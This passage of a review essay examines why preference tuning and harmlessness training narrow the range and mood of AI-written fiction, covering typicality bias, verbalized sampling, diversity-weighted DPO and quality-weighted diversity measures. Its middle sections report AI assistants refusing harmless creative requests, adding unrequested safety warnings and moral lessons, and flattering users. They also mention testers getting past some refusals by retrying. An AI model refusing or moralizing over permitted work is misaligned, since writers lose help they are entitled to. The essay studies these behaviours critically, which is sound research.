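The formula multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(*d*/β), where *d* is the difference in their rewards, so a small β can turn a slight preference among raters into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. Suppose the reference model writes four lighthouse stories equally often, and one has a reward 0.2 higher than the others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way of turning rewards into choices, raters would pick that story over any one of the others only 55 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the optimal model writes it 29 per cent of the time. At 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the share is 71 per cent, and at 0.05 it is 95 per cent.

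The reward scores each answer alone, so it gives no credit for variety across answers. Only the KL penalty protects variety, by keeping the model near its starting point. Real training runs may stop well short of the optimum, so these percentages show the direction of the effect rather than its expected size.

Training under the same formula does not always reduce variety. If all four stories have the same reward, the optimal model is the reference model. If raters favoured the rarer stories, training would even out the probabilities. Anyone predicting narrowing among equally good stories must therefore explain why raters would favour what the model already tends to write.

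### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues propose such a reason, which they call typicality bias: people tend to prefer text that is familiar, fluent and predictable. They point to psychological research on mere exposure, in which people come to like things they have met often, and on processing fluency, in which text that is easy to read seems truer and better. They use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

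$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where *r*_true is the answer's real merit, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. In the formula for the optimum, the noise cancels and the bias becomes an extra power of π_ref:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

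Suppose a reference model uses three equally good plots with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so the exponent is 2. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If the plots are completely different, the effective number of plots falls from 2.8 to 2.3. With an exponent of 5, the first plot would make up 92 per cent of the output. Quality plays no part in this, because the bias only affects the choice between equally good answers. Fiction has many such choices, which would explain why stories lose more diversity than arithmetic does.

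West and Potts's random-number results partly fit this account, because post-training amplified a bias toward 7 that the base models already had. But post-training seems to have done more than sharpen the base models' output distributions. If it had only sharpened them, a higher temperature should have undone the effect, at least for single-token answers, and it didn't.

### Testing the bias in preference data

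Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset whose raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness score than an answer one standard deviation less typical.

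They then sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one 54 to 62 per cent of the time. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, which makes the result relevant to newer recipes such as Olmo 3's, in which language models supply most of the preferences. The psychology of familiarity doesn't obviously apply to a machine judge, but a judge trained on human preferences could have picked up the same bias.

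These results show that typicality and preference are correlated, but they probably overstate the bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. The four additional datasets have no control for merit.

The size of the estimate is also a problem, because the regression uses the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale is about 0.003 on the whole-answer scale. At a β of 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.03 rather than 6.7. Small changes in the exponent can still matter when whole answers differ greatly in probability, but the HelpSteer result doesn't show that real training produces an exponent close to 2.

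It is also unclear how strong the bias is for imaginative writing. In West and Potts's small set of poetry contests, preference was almost unrelated to originality. A strong bias toward the familiar should have produced a clearly negative correlation.

Where raters are biased toward conventional answers, collecting more preference data of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would preserve it.

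### What a different prompt recovers

If tuning makes a model's most typical answer dominate, the other answers may still be available to a user who asks differently. Zhang and colleagues tried a method they call verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five answers instead of one, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample them from the full range of possibilities or from the unlikely end of it. When asked for a distribution of stories, the model's most likely reply is a set of stories that can differ from one another, rather than the typical story it would most likely give if asked to "write a story".

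They prove only that such a reply can reproduce the base model's distribution if the model states the right probabilities. There is some evidence that the stated probabilities carry information, at least on a simple question. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the US states with probabilities, its figures closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of pretraining text.

In one example, the story had to begin "Without a goodbye,". Three direct requests each produced a story in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's farewell email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

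In the main story test, each model wrote 30 stories for each of 100 openings. Diversity is the mean embedding distance, as a percentage, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality. The table gives results for five of the models, all since superseded.

| Model | Diversity, one story per request | Diversity, five per request | Diversity, five with probabilities | Quality, one per request | Quality, five with probabilities |
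|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 29.2 | 59.7 | 54.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.0 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 62.2 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 29.6 | 34.6 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8 | 28.6 | 34.8 | 43.8 | 37.8 |

Diversity rose in every case, but quality fell somewhat for four of the five models. Quality fell less in a variant that asked for further batches of five later in the conversation. Poems also became more varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro's diversity score for poems rose from 13.4 to 28.2 with hardly any change in quality, while GPT-4.1's rose from 10.6 to 15.2 and its quality fell from 68.6 to 63.7.

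Part of the gain comes from asking for five stories at once, since a model that has its earlier stories in context can avoid repeating them. For GPT-4.1 this accounts for most of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found verbalized sampling no better than a plain request for all the answers together, in tests that included simple questions with many possible answers. In human ratings of DeepSeek-R1's stories, however, adding probabilities made more difference than asking for five at once. On a scale from 1 to 4, readers rated plot diversity at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for five at once and 3.06 for five with probabilities. But each score is based on only 30 pairs of stories, most of them rated by one person.

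Zhang and colleagues also compared the prompts on poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4. After DPO, direct requests scored 10.8, or 24 per cent of the base model's diversity, while verbalized sampling kept about 67 per cent, so the model still had much of the lost range. However, the score for direct requests had already fallen to 20.8 after SFT, before any preference tuning. About 70 per cent of the total loss therefore came from SFT, which the argument about preferences doesn't directly cover.

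A defender of the view could reply that SFT does not inherently narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that SFT can leave a model less or more diverse than its target data, depending on the model and dataset. If the SFT answers come from preference-tuned models, as they may in many recipes, SFT could pass on narrowing that preference tuning caused earlier. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

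The prompt's success is also weak evidence for typicality bias in particular. It shows that the default answer had become dominant while others remained available, which SFT or harmlessness training could also cause.

### Preference tuning that rewards unusual stories

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts. The base version of Llama 3 8B gave answers with 8.1 distinct meanings on average and the aligned version 2.6, while the average quality score rose from 1.28 to 7.62. Comparisons of finished models like this one can make it seem that higher quality requires less variety. Changing what preference tuning rewards is a direct way to test whether it has to reduce variety this much.

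Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, did this with stories from a Reddit forum, where several people answer the same prompt and readers vote for the stories they like. Starting from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they ran SFT on the stories and then DPO on pairs in which one story had more votes than the other. In their modified version, each pair counts in proportion to the winning story's deviation, its average embedding distance from the other stories for that prompt:

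$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta^{w}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y^w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *y^w* is the winning story, *y^l* is the losing one, and σ is the logistic function. δ^w is the winner's deviation, rescaled so that each prompt's weights average 1 and its least unusual story gets a weight of 0. Without δ^w, this is ordinary DPO.

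In an idealized case, each pair of stories comes up many times and either can win. If readers choose story *a* over story *b* with odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, the weights make the model learn odds of δ_a·*p* to δ_b·(1 − *p*) at the optimum. This is the same as adding log δ to each story's reward as a bonus for being different, whereas typicality bias adds a bonus for being probable.

Chung and colleagues had the models write four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts, and scored quality with a model trained to predict votes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other ready-made models scored high on quality and low on diversity. Ordinary DPO raised the quality score above that of the SFT model and either lowered diversity or left it about the same. The best modified model, a Llama that used deviation in both meaning and style, came close to the human stories in semantic diversity and fell slightly short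 of them in stylistic diversity. Its quality score was slightly below GPT-4o's when GPT-4o was instructed to avoid its earlier stories.

Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They judged the modified model's set more diverse than GPT-4o's every time, and chose it as having the best story 68 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for GPT-4o's. Compared with ordinary DPO, the modified model won on diversity by 62 to 26 per cent, although the judges agreed with one another little more than they would have by chance. Its lead over DPO on quality, 50 to 34 per cent, was not statistically significant.

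Some of the added variety may come from stories that don't follow the prompt. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," all four of GPT-4o's stories were about someone newly in charge who doubts himself. The modified model's stories included one about a bear prince facing an arranged marriage, but also one about a child diver whose family hunts marine spirits and one about a couple sheltering from a storm, neither with an obvious king. The method also produced lower-quality stories when the data had at most four stories per prompt, probably because too many winning stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight fixed this but reduced diversity somewhat.

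Other attempts at diversity-aware training have run into measurement problems. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) reimplemented DivPO, an earlier method that trains on pairs in which the preferred response is more diverse than the rejected one. They found that the preferred stories were about 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, so a model could seem more diverse by learning to write shorter stories. When they kept the two stories within five words of each other, 3,000 pairs were still enough to raise diversity with little change in quality.

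*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* criticizes these methods for relying on surface measures such as wording and embedding distance. It reports that even after training meant to preserve diversity, stories still converge in their emotional arcs and types of opening. A model could therefore match people on embedding distance and still write stories with the same emotional arc.

Even so, the results suggest that preference tuning need not greatly reduce variety. The loss depends on what the preferences reward and how varied the examples are. Chung and colleagues' ordinary DPO models were also more diverse than the ready-made ones. They suggest this may be because their data paired each prompt with many different human stories. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) get a similar result with instruction tuning, by teaching a model to insert markers that switch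 it into a more creative mode. Human judges rated its stories more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained models in 70.3 per cent of cases.

If a model can keep its range while readers still like its stories, then it doesn't have to become narrow to be helpful. The narrowing would be a side effect of training that scores answers one at a time and doesn't reward variety. But Chung and colleagues trained specialized story-writing models rather than general assistants. Wang and colleagues warn that training for diversity can make a model less safe and helpful, which is one reason they instead mix the outputs of a base model and an aligned one.

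### The same mechanism in harmlessness preferences

Chung and colleagues' data contained votes on stories but no harmlessness comparisons, so harmlessness training was not the cause when ordinary DPO reduced diversity in their experiment. This supports the view that preference tuning can narrow a model's range without safety data. But the reduction was smaller than the diversity gap between their models and the ready-made ones, so there may be other causes.

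The formula for the optimum applies to both harmlessness and helpfulness preferences. When a developer trains on both, the reward on a story prompt is in effect a sum of two parts, and either can favour some plots over others. Which part matters more depends on how strongly each one favours one lighthouse story over another. Safety prompts were a small part of Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO data, but that doesn't show that harmlessness preferences had less effect on its stories. Zhang and colleagues didn't report typicality bias separately for harmlessness comparisons, where raters might well favour familiar refusals.

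The two kinds of preference could produce nearly the same diversity score. Take the three equally good plots from earlier, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose the second is a murder. Typicality bias with an exponent of 2 changes the probabilities to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If there is no typicality bias but harmlessness training lowers the murder plot's reward by 0.2, with β at 0.1, they become 0.68, 0.05 and 0.27. The effective number of plots is 2.3 in the first case and 2.2 in the second, but typicality bias roughly halves the probability of the third plot, while the harmlessness penalty nearly eliminates the murder and makes the third plot more likely.

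## The view that harmlessness training has a creative cost of its own

Fiction depends on characters who lie, betray one another, kill and despair, and much of a story's tension comes from the chance that they will get away with the harm they do. Harmlessness training steers a model away from this material. On this view, it would remove things that stories need even if the rest of post-training did not narrow the range of what the model writes.

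Harmlessness training gives a model little reason to treat fiction as an exception. The crowdworkers who labelled Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data relied largely on intuition to pick the more harmful of two replies, and a cruel speech by a character can look much like a cruel reply by the model. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, list harassment, sexual exploitation, extremism, hate and self-harm among the topics OpenAI trains its models to refuse, and point out that many of these are central to novels and films.

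The losses from avoiding different kinds of content could multiply. Suppose a story can include or leave out each of five ingredients: deceit, cruelty, sex, despair and a wrong that goes unpunished. That allows 32 combinations, but a model that avoids just two of the ingredients is left with eight. If deceit is one of the two, the model would also lose many stories that nobody would call dark, such as comedies whose plots depend on lies.

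Writers and researchers complain that aligned models refuse dark material, moralize, force happy endings and write weak villains. The evidence varies by complaint, and some of it fits explanations other than harmlessness training just as well.

### Refusals

For *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues recruited 17 students from US creative-writing programmes to write 30 short pieces with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the study is still a good record of what writers disliked. One writer asked for more detail about two friends who sleep together after too much wine, and the model declined on the grounds that this might offend a general audience. Another asked for a description of a "man-hating feminist lesbian artist's apartment". Its reply included an objection to the stereotype, changed the theme and described a room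 with colourful tapestries and patterned curtains.

*Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022) had already reported a similar problem with Google's LaMDA, which had safety fine-tuning. Professional writers found that it tended to avoid showing people being mean. Refusals can be linked fairly directly to harmlessness training because the model often gives appropriateness or safety as its reason.

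Current systems still refuse some harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, found that Claude Fable 5 rejected four of its creative prompts as "violative cyber content". An image model rejected a request for a map of an escape from a mental hospital. The testers got past some refusals by trying again and others by explaining that the content was fictional. They attribute the refusals to new safety filters. Such filters may be separate from the model, so these refusals don't necessarily reflect anything the model learned about stories.

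Refusals also can't explain most of the measured loss of diversity. A refusal leaves the user with no story, whereas the diversity studies mostly found too many similar stories, on subjects such as coffee and the weather that no model would refuse. Writers can also see a refusal and reword the request or use another model, but they would find it much harder to notice that a model has stopped proposing a certain kind of plot.

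### Moral lessons

A model can also comply with a request and add a warning. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a user asking how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game. The model gave advice about the game, then warned that such actions might violate safety policies on promoting violence. An automated judge classified this as a normal answer, so it would not be counted in a study of refusal rates. The warning probably comes from harmlessness training, since it mentions safety policies.

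Most moralizing in stories is harder to trace to its source. One writer in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study complained that every ending amounted to "Here is the lesson learnt". Another was writing a horror story about alligators, and the model had the heroine realize that they were not monsters, only animals trying to survive. The writer had to ask for alligators that were "unreadable and neutral". *Experimental Narratives* (2023) also found that stories by GPT models of that period tended to end on a moral.

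Later models still moralize in their stories. *StoryScope* (2026) scored AI stories about 20 per cent higher than human ones for explicitness and moralizing, on a scale from 1 to 5. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that characters in model-written stories were more stylized than those in human stories, and conjectures that such archetypes help to convey a moral.

Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, tried to provoke moralizing and other unwanted behaviour in a co-writing assistant. They held 24 sessions with a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, each combining one of four literary forms, such as a folktale or a poem, with one of six topics. At set points the user wrote a message meant to trigger a particular behaviour, and the three authors judged whether the behaviour appeared. The table gives the majority verdicts for three of the five behaviours they studied.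 Kappa measures agreement between the judges, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Behaviour | What the user wrote | Sessions with the behaviour | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Asked for praise for brushing their teeth with soda | 91.7% | 0.11 |
| Moralizing | Wanted the hero to learn that only lying could save the day | 25.0% | 0.45 |
| Tone policing | Asked for a character's dialogue in slang | 20.8% | 0.63 |

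The 25.0 per cent figure is only six sessions, and the 20.8 per cent figure is five. The judges also barely agreed about sycophancy, the most common behaviour.

Li and colleagues describe these behaviours as frequent by-products of safety alignment, but they didn't test this, and some of their results fit it poorly. Moralizing appeared in five of the 12 sessions on harmless topics, such as making breakfast, but in only one of the 12 on serial killers, narcissists and viruses. They suggest this is because the model was briefer and more cautious on sensitive topics. The difference could also be chance, since the six moralizing sessions would split at least this unevenly about 15 per cent of the time if the topic had no effect. Sycophancy seems more likely to come from helpfulness tuning, since people who rate answers may well like being agreed with.

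Helpfulness tuning could produce the moral lessons too. Raters tend to like an assistant that makes its point clearly, and this preference could also favor stories that state their theme. *StoryScope* treats moralizing as part of a wider tendency to over-explain, with AI stories spelling out what human writers leave readers to infer. One of Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers likewise thought that GPT-3.5 produced something closer to an essay, with a clear development and conclusion.

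### Happy endings

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, compared plot summaries of recent films with summaries that GPT-4, another model now long superseded, wrote from each film's genre, a reworded title and the opening situation. Three trained annotators read each of 440 summaries and classified the main character's changing fortunes into one of seven arcs. The shares of three arcs differed sharply between the film summaries and GPT-4's.

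| Story arc | Human | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The two falling arcs made up nearly a quarter of the human plots and 3 per cent of GPT-4's. More than half of GPT-4's plots followed a single arc, in which the character gets into trouble and finds a way out. This was also the most common arc in the human plots, but GPT-4 used it more often. GPT-4's plots also reached the major setback and the climax too early and had less suspense from the midpoint on.

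Tian and colleagues offer RLHF as "one possible explanation" for the missing sad endings. Their caution is appropriate because RLHF can reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also found that prompting a model to reason about story arcs made its plots 45 per cent more diverse than plain prompting did. Users who knew to ask could therefore still get at least some of the missing variety.

Rettberg and Wigers found a similar preference for comfort on a much larger scale. They had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all, using the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential American story" and its equivalents for other nationalities. In the typical American story, a woman returns from the big city to her small home town, finds that people have lost touch with their history, organizes a community event and decides to stay. In one story for Ghana, the young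 people of a village have forgotten its traditions, and the protagonist revives them with a festival. The Norwegian stories often add forest spirits to much the same plot.

These stories sanitize real conflicts and contain almost no romance. Even in the Palestinian stories, which do involve conflict, the characters mostly stand firm together, often near an olive tree. Rettberg and Wigers based these conclusions on word counts across the whole set and a close reading of the stories from four countries, with samples from many others. They tested only one small model with a deliberately bare prompt, and they acknowledge that a writer who develops a story with a model can get far more interesting results. The article was still awaiting peer review when they published it.

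A taboo on harm might explain why these stories lack wars and crimes, but not why so many of the protagonists solve their problem by organizing a festival. Stories about a couple opening a restaurant or two friends crossing a desert would be equally harmless. Rettberg and Wigers put more weight on the way language models amplify common patterns in their training data, and they note that Hallmark films had very uniform stories long before AI.

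### Weak villains

The most systematic evidence for the view comes from role-play. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models play bad characters less convincingly than good ones. They chose 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from Jean Valjean at the top to Joffrey Baratheon at the bottom. Each model received a character profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform the part as an expert actor. A language model then listed everything that was out of character and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score for fidelity to the character was

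$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where *D* is the sum of these ratings, *D_m* the single worst one and *T* the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the greater risk of error in a long dialogue.

| Moral level | Average fidelity score | Share of characters in the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 46.3% |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 27.5% |
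| Villains | 2.62 | 2.6% |

The scores fell at every level, and the drop from flawed but good characters to egoists was by far the largest. Among the traits typical of villains, hypocrisy had the highest average penalty (3.55), followed by deceit (3.54), selfishness (3.52), and suspicion and paranoia (3.47 each). Yi and colleagues argue that the traits with the highest penalties are the ones that assistants learn to avoid.

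The pattern was the same whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as someone playing the character, and letting models reason before they answered didn't help. The rarity of villains in fiction can't fully explain the pattern either, because the models played egoists much worse than moral paragons even though egoists are more common in the full dataset.

The way the models failed is harder to reconcile with the theory. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to charm her way into a rival king's tower. GLM-4.6, the model with the best villain score, wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with open insults and threats of violence. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may penalize deceptive language more than plain aggression. But they didn't test this, and training against harm would presumably discourage threats as well. Subtle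 manipulation may simply be harder to write, because the model has to keep track of what each character wants, knows and hides.

Their own trait figures raise a similar doubt. Loyal villains had an average penalty of 3.74, compared with 3.33 for cruel ones. Only 23 villains were loyal, but even loyal moral paragons had a higher penalty (3.43) than cruel villains. Loyalty hardly conflicts with harmlessness training, so some traits must be hard to portray for other reasons.

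Yi and colleagues also argue that models known for strong safety training, such as the Claude family, do especially badly at playing villains. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th of 18 on their villain ranking, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked lower, and the study has no independent measure of how much safety training any model received. Under the scoring formula, the overall gap between paragons and villains equals about one extra minor lapse per character. The result is real evidence that aligned models have trouble with selfish and deceitful characters, but the study tests how well models play a given part, and a model could do that badly and still invent a wide variety of plots.

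### Other explanations for pleasant stories

Chakrabarty, Tian, Yi, Li, Rettberg and their co-authors tested only finished assistants. They tested no base models and no helpful-only models, which are tuned to be helpful without any harmlessness training. Their results are therefore consistent with at least two other explanations.

Stories may become more cheerful because people who are asked only which answer is better tend to choose the more pleasant one, even if they never think about harm. West and Potts's poetry contests suggest this, since preference correlated with pleasantness. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, the models that score answers during RLHF, and found that they scored positive words higher than negative ones. This is weak evidence, because the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever and positive words were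 better answers. Stronger evidence is that eight of the ten models also distinguished more sharply between degrees of positive feeling than of negative feeling.

The bias in individual judgements may be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed human preference data and found slightly more joy and love in the chosen answers, but sentiment barely separated them from the rejected ones. But preference tuning can turn a slight tendency into a large one, as the formula for its optimum shows. Refusals also did little to separate chosen from rejected answers, so the analysis doesn't favour the harmlessness explanation.

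Readers don't always want comfortable stories. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites research in which human-written endings were more surprising than models' endings and better liked. Someone who reads a story for its ending may have different tastes from a rater working through a queue of chatbot answers, and assistants are shaped mostly by judgements like the rater's.

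The other explanation is that the cheerful plots come from pretraining. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, argue that models absorb the conventions of human storytelling, in which conflicts lead to resolutions and prosocial characters predominate. They attribute the weak villains to these conventions too, and add that safety alignment is itself a product of training on such text. Their paper reviews existing research and includes no new experiments. They also concede that RLHF changes models so much that it is difficult to trace the models' behaviour to storytelling conventions.

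The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that GPT-4 merely copied human plots. It wrote far fewer falling arcs than copying should have produced, at least if films are a fair guide to human plots. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) also reports that post-training itself reduces the thematic and emotional variation in models' fiction. But the initial tendency could still have come from human writing. Post-training may have amplified an existing bias toward plots in which someone gets into trouble and finds a way out, as it did with the preference for the number 7.

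A base model would help test this. If it wrote as few falling arcs as GPT-4 did, post-training couldn't be the cause. If it wrote plenty of them and a helpful-only model wrote few, the raters' taste for pleasant text would be the better explanation. The evidence would point to harmlessness training only if adding harmlessness data made falling arcs rarer still.

Harm avoidance may affect even a base model, because developers filter some of its training text. Rettberg and Wigers note that filters meant to remove pornography and hate speech from web data have also removed legitimate pages about same-sex marriage. A base model could therefore be missing some subjects before post-training begins, and comparing it with its aligned version wouldn't reveal the loss.

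### Mood and range

Even if harmlessness training makes a model's stories more cheerful, it does not necessarily make them less varied. A model that writes only tragedies can also be narrow, for example if a lighthouse keeper drowns in every story.

The table compares five imaginary models. Each chooses plots at random from its own list. The plots on a list are all equally likely and completely different. The last column gives the average number of different plots in ten stories.

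| Plots the model can write | Share of dark stories | Effective number of plots | Different plots in ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hopeful, ten dark | 50% | 20 | 8.0 |
| Ten hopeful | 0% | 10 | 6.5 |
| Ten dark | 100% | 10 | 6.5 |
| One hopeful, one dark | 50% | 2 | 2.0 |
| One dark | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |

The second and third models are equally varied, although their moods are opposite. The fourth has the same balance of moods as the first but only a tenth of its range. If each plot has one mood, entropy separates the two effects exactly:

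$$H(\text{plot}) = H(\text{mood}) + \sum_m p(m)\,H(\text{plot}\mid m)$$

The first term measures how evenly the model divides its stories between moods, and the second measures the variety within each mood. With natural logarithms, exp(*H*) is the effective number of plots, so the first model's 20 plots are two moods with ten plots each. When two moods are equally varied, dropping one can at most halve the effective number of plots.

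The largest measured losses are hard to attribute to the removal of dark plots alone. In the table, removing every dark plot lowers the number of different plots in ten stories from 8.0 to 6.5. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the aligned model's answers had only about a third as many distinct meanings as the base model's. Not all of their prompts asked for stories, and the table assumes that plots are equally likely, which real plots aren't. Still, such a large drop suggests that the aligned model had also become less varied within the moods it kept.

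The difference in falling arcs that Tian and colleagues found is mainly a shift in mood. The festivals in the stories Rettberg and Wigers studied show a loss of range, because hopeful stories could have had many other plots. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found both effects in science fiction. Characters in the models' stories had more positive relationships than those in human stories, and their social networks varied less in structure from story to story.

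A defender of the view could reply that the two effects are connected. Hopeful stories also need danger and deceit to give their heroes something to overcome. If harmlessness training makes a model avoid these ingredients, it might write only about minor problems, which a festival can plausibly solve. The training would then reduce variety among hopeful stories too, as in the example with five ingredients.

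Testing this requires measuring diversity separately for stories of the same mood. *Narrative Landscape* (2026) came close to this by instructing GPT-5 to write as a hopeful, bleak, bold or conservative writer and computing diversity scores for each instruction. But GPT-5 had already been through all of its post-training, so differences between the scores can't show which part of that training affected them.

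## The view that much of the measured loss is not a loss of creativity

Some researchers doubt that much of a base model's extra variety is worth having. Base models often drift off the task, and this stray text raises their diversity scores. On this view, post-training mostly removes text that nobody wanted, and users can still get much of the seemingly lost range by changing their prompts. If so, the views that blame preference tuning or harmlessness training overestimate how much creativity is lost, because they assume that the extra variety is valuable.

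### Diversity among good outputs

Suppose an aligned model writes ten coherent stories about a lighthouse keeper, and the embedding distance between any two of them is 0.3. A base model writes six coherent stories, also 0.3 apart, and four pieces of junk, each 0.9 away from everything else. Of the base model's 45 pairs, 15 consist of two stories and 30 include junk, so the mean distance is (15 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.9) / 45, or 0.70. By this measure the base model looks more than twice as diverse, although its coherent stories are no more varied than the aligned model's.

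Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, proposed a measure that gives no credit for junk. For stories, they define the distance between two outputs *g* and *g′* as

$$d(g,g') = V(g)\,V(g')\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{Sim}(g,g')\bigr)$$

where *V* is quality and Sim is similarity, both from 0 to 1. The language model GPT-4.1 mini supplied both ratings.

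This corrects one distortion but introduces another. The table applies it to the invented models, with a quality of 1 for each story and 0 for each piece of junk. The last row adds a second base model, whose stories are twice as far apart.

| Model | Mean distance, all pairs | Weighted by quality | Pairs of stories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned: ten stories, 0.3 apart | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Base: six stories, 0.3 apart, and junk | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
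| Base: six stories, 0.6 apart, and junk | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The second base model's stories are twice as varied as the aligned model's, but its quality-weighted score is still lower. That score measures how much usable variety someone gets from a fixed number of samples, which is often what matters in practice, but it doesn't show which model can write the wider range of good stories.

Shypula and colleagues had models write stories for 100 Reddit prompts. Using statistical tests, they found that preference-tuned models had higher quality-weighted diversity than both base and SFT models. The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 and its aligned versions, prompted without examples.

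| Model | Quality | Diversity | Quality-weighted diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 32 | 70 | 10 |
| 8B Tulu, SFT | 59 | 60 | 20 |
| 8B Tulu, DPO | 89 | 31 | 18 |
| 8B Tulu, full recipe | 91 | 25 | 19 |
| 8B Llama-Instruct | 37 | 48 | 6 |
| 70B base | 56 | 60 | 18 |
| 70B Tulu, SFT | 68 | 57 | 23 |
| 70B Tulu, DPO | 90 | 25 | 18 |
| 70B Tulu, full recipe | 92 | 21 | 16 |
| 70B Llama-Instruct | 69 | 29 | 11 |

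At 8 billion parameters, the base model's lead over the full Tulu model disappears when the measure includes quality. At 70 billion parameters, the base model writes better stories and stays slightly ahead. The noise objection may therefore weaken as base models improve.

The raw scores only partly support the published conclusion. Across three prompt formats and two generations of Llama, Tulu's preference-tuned models scored higher than their base models in 19 of 21 comparisons, but Meta's chat models scored lower than their base models in 10 of 12. Tulu's reinforcement-learning models scored higher than their SFT versions in only four of nine comparisons, although the statistical tests showed a large and significant advantage for the reinforcement-learning models.

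Quality is also much easier to check in code than in fiction. Shypula and colleagues ran a parallel test on 108 open-ended programming tasks, where a program is valid if it runs without errors on every test input, and two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs. Stories have no comparable test. GPT-4.1 mini may favor pleasant, conventional writing, as the usual raters do. If so, it would score some of the unusual stories whose loss is in question lower.

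For a fairer comparison, Shypula and colleagues also looked at only the valid programs in the programming test. Among these, programs from preference-tuned models were less varied than those from SFT models. The preference-tuned models still produced more diversity overall because many more of their programs were valid.

### Originality with quality included

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, made a similar correction to originality. They measured the share of a text's n-grams that do not appear in the model's training data, then combined it with a quality score from GPT-4o:

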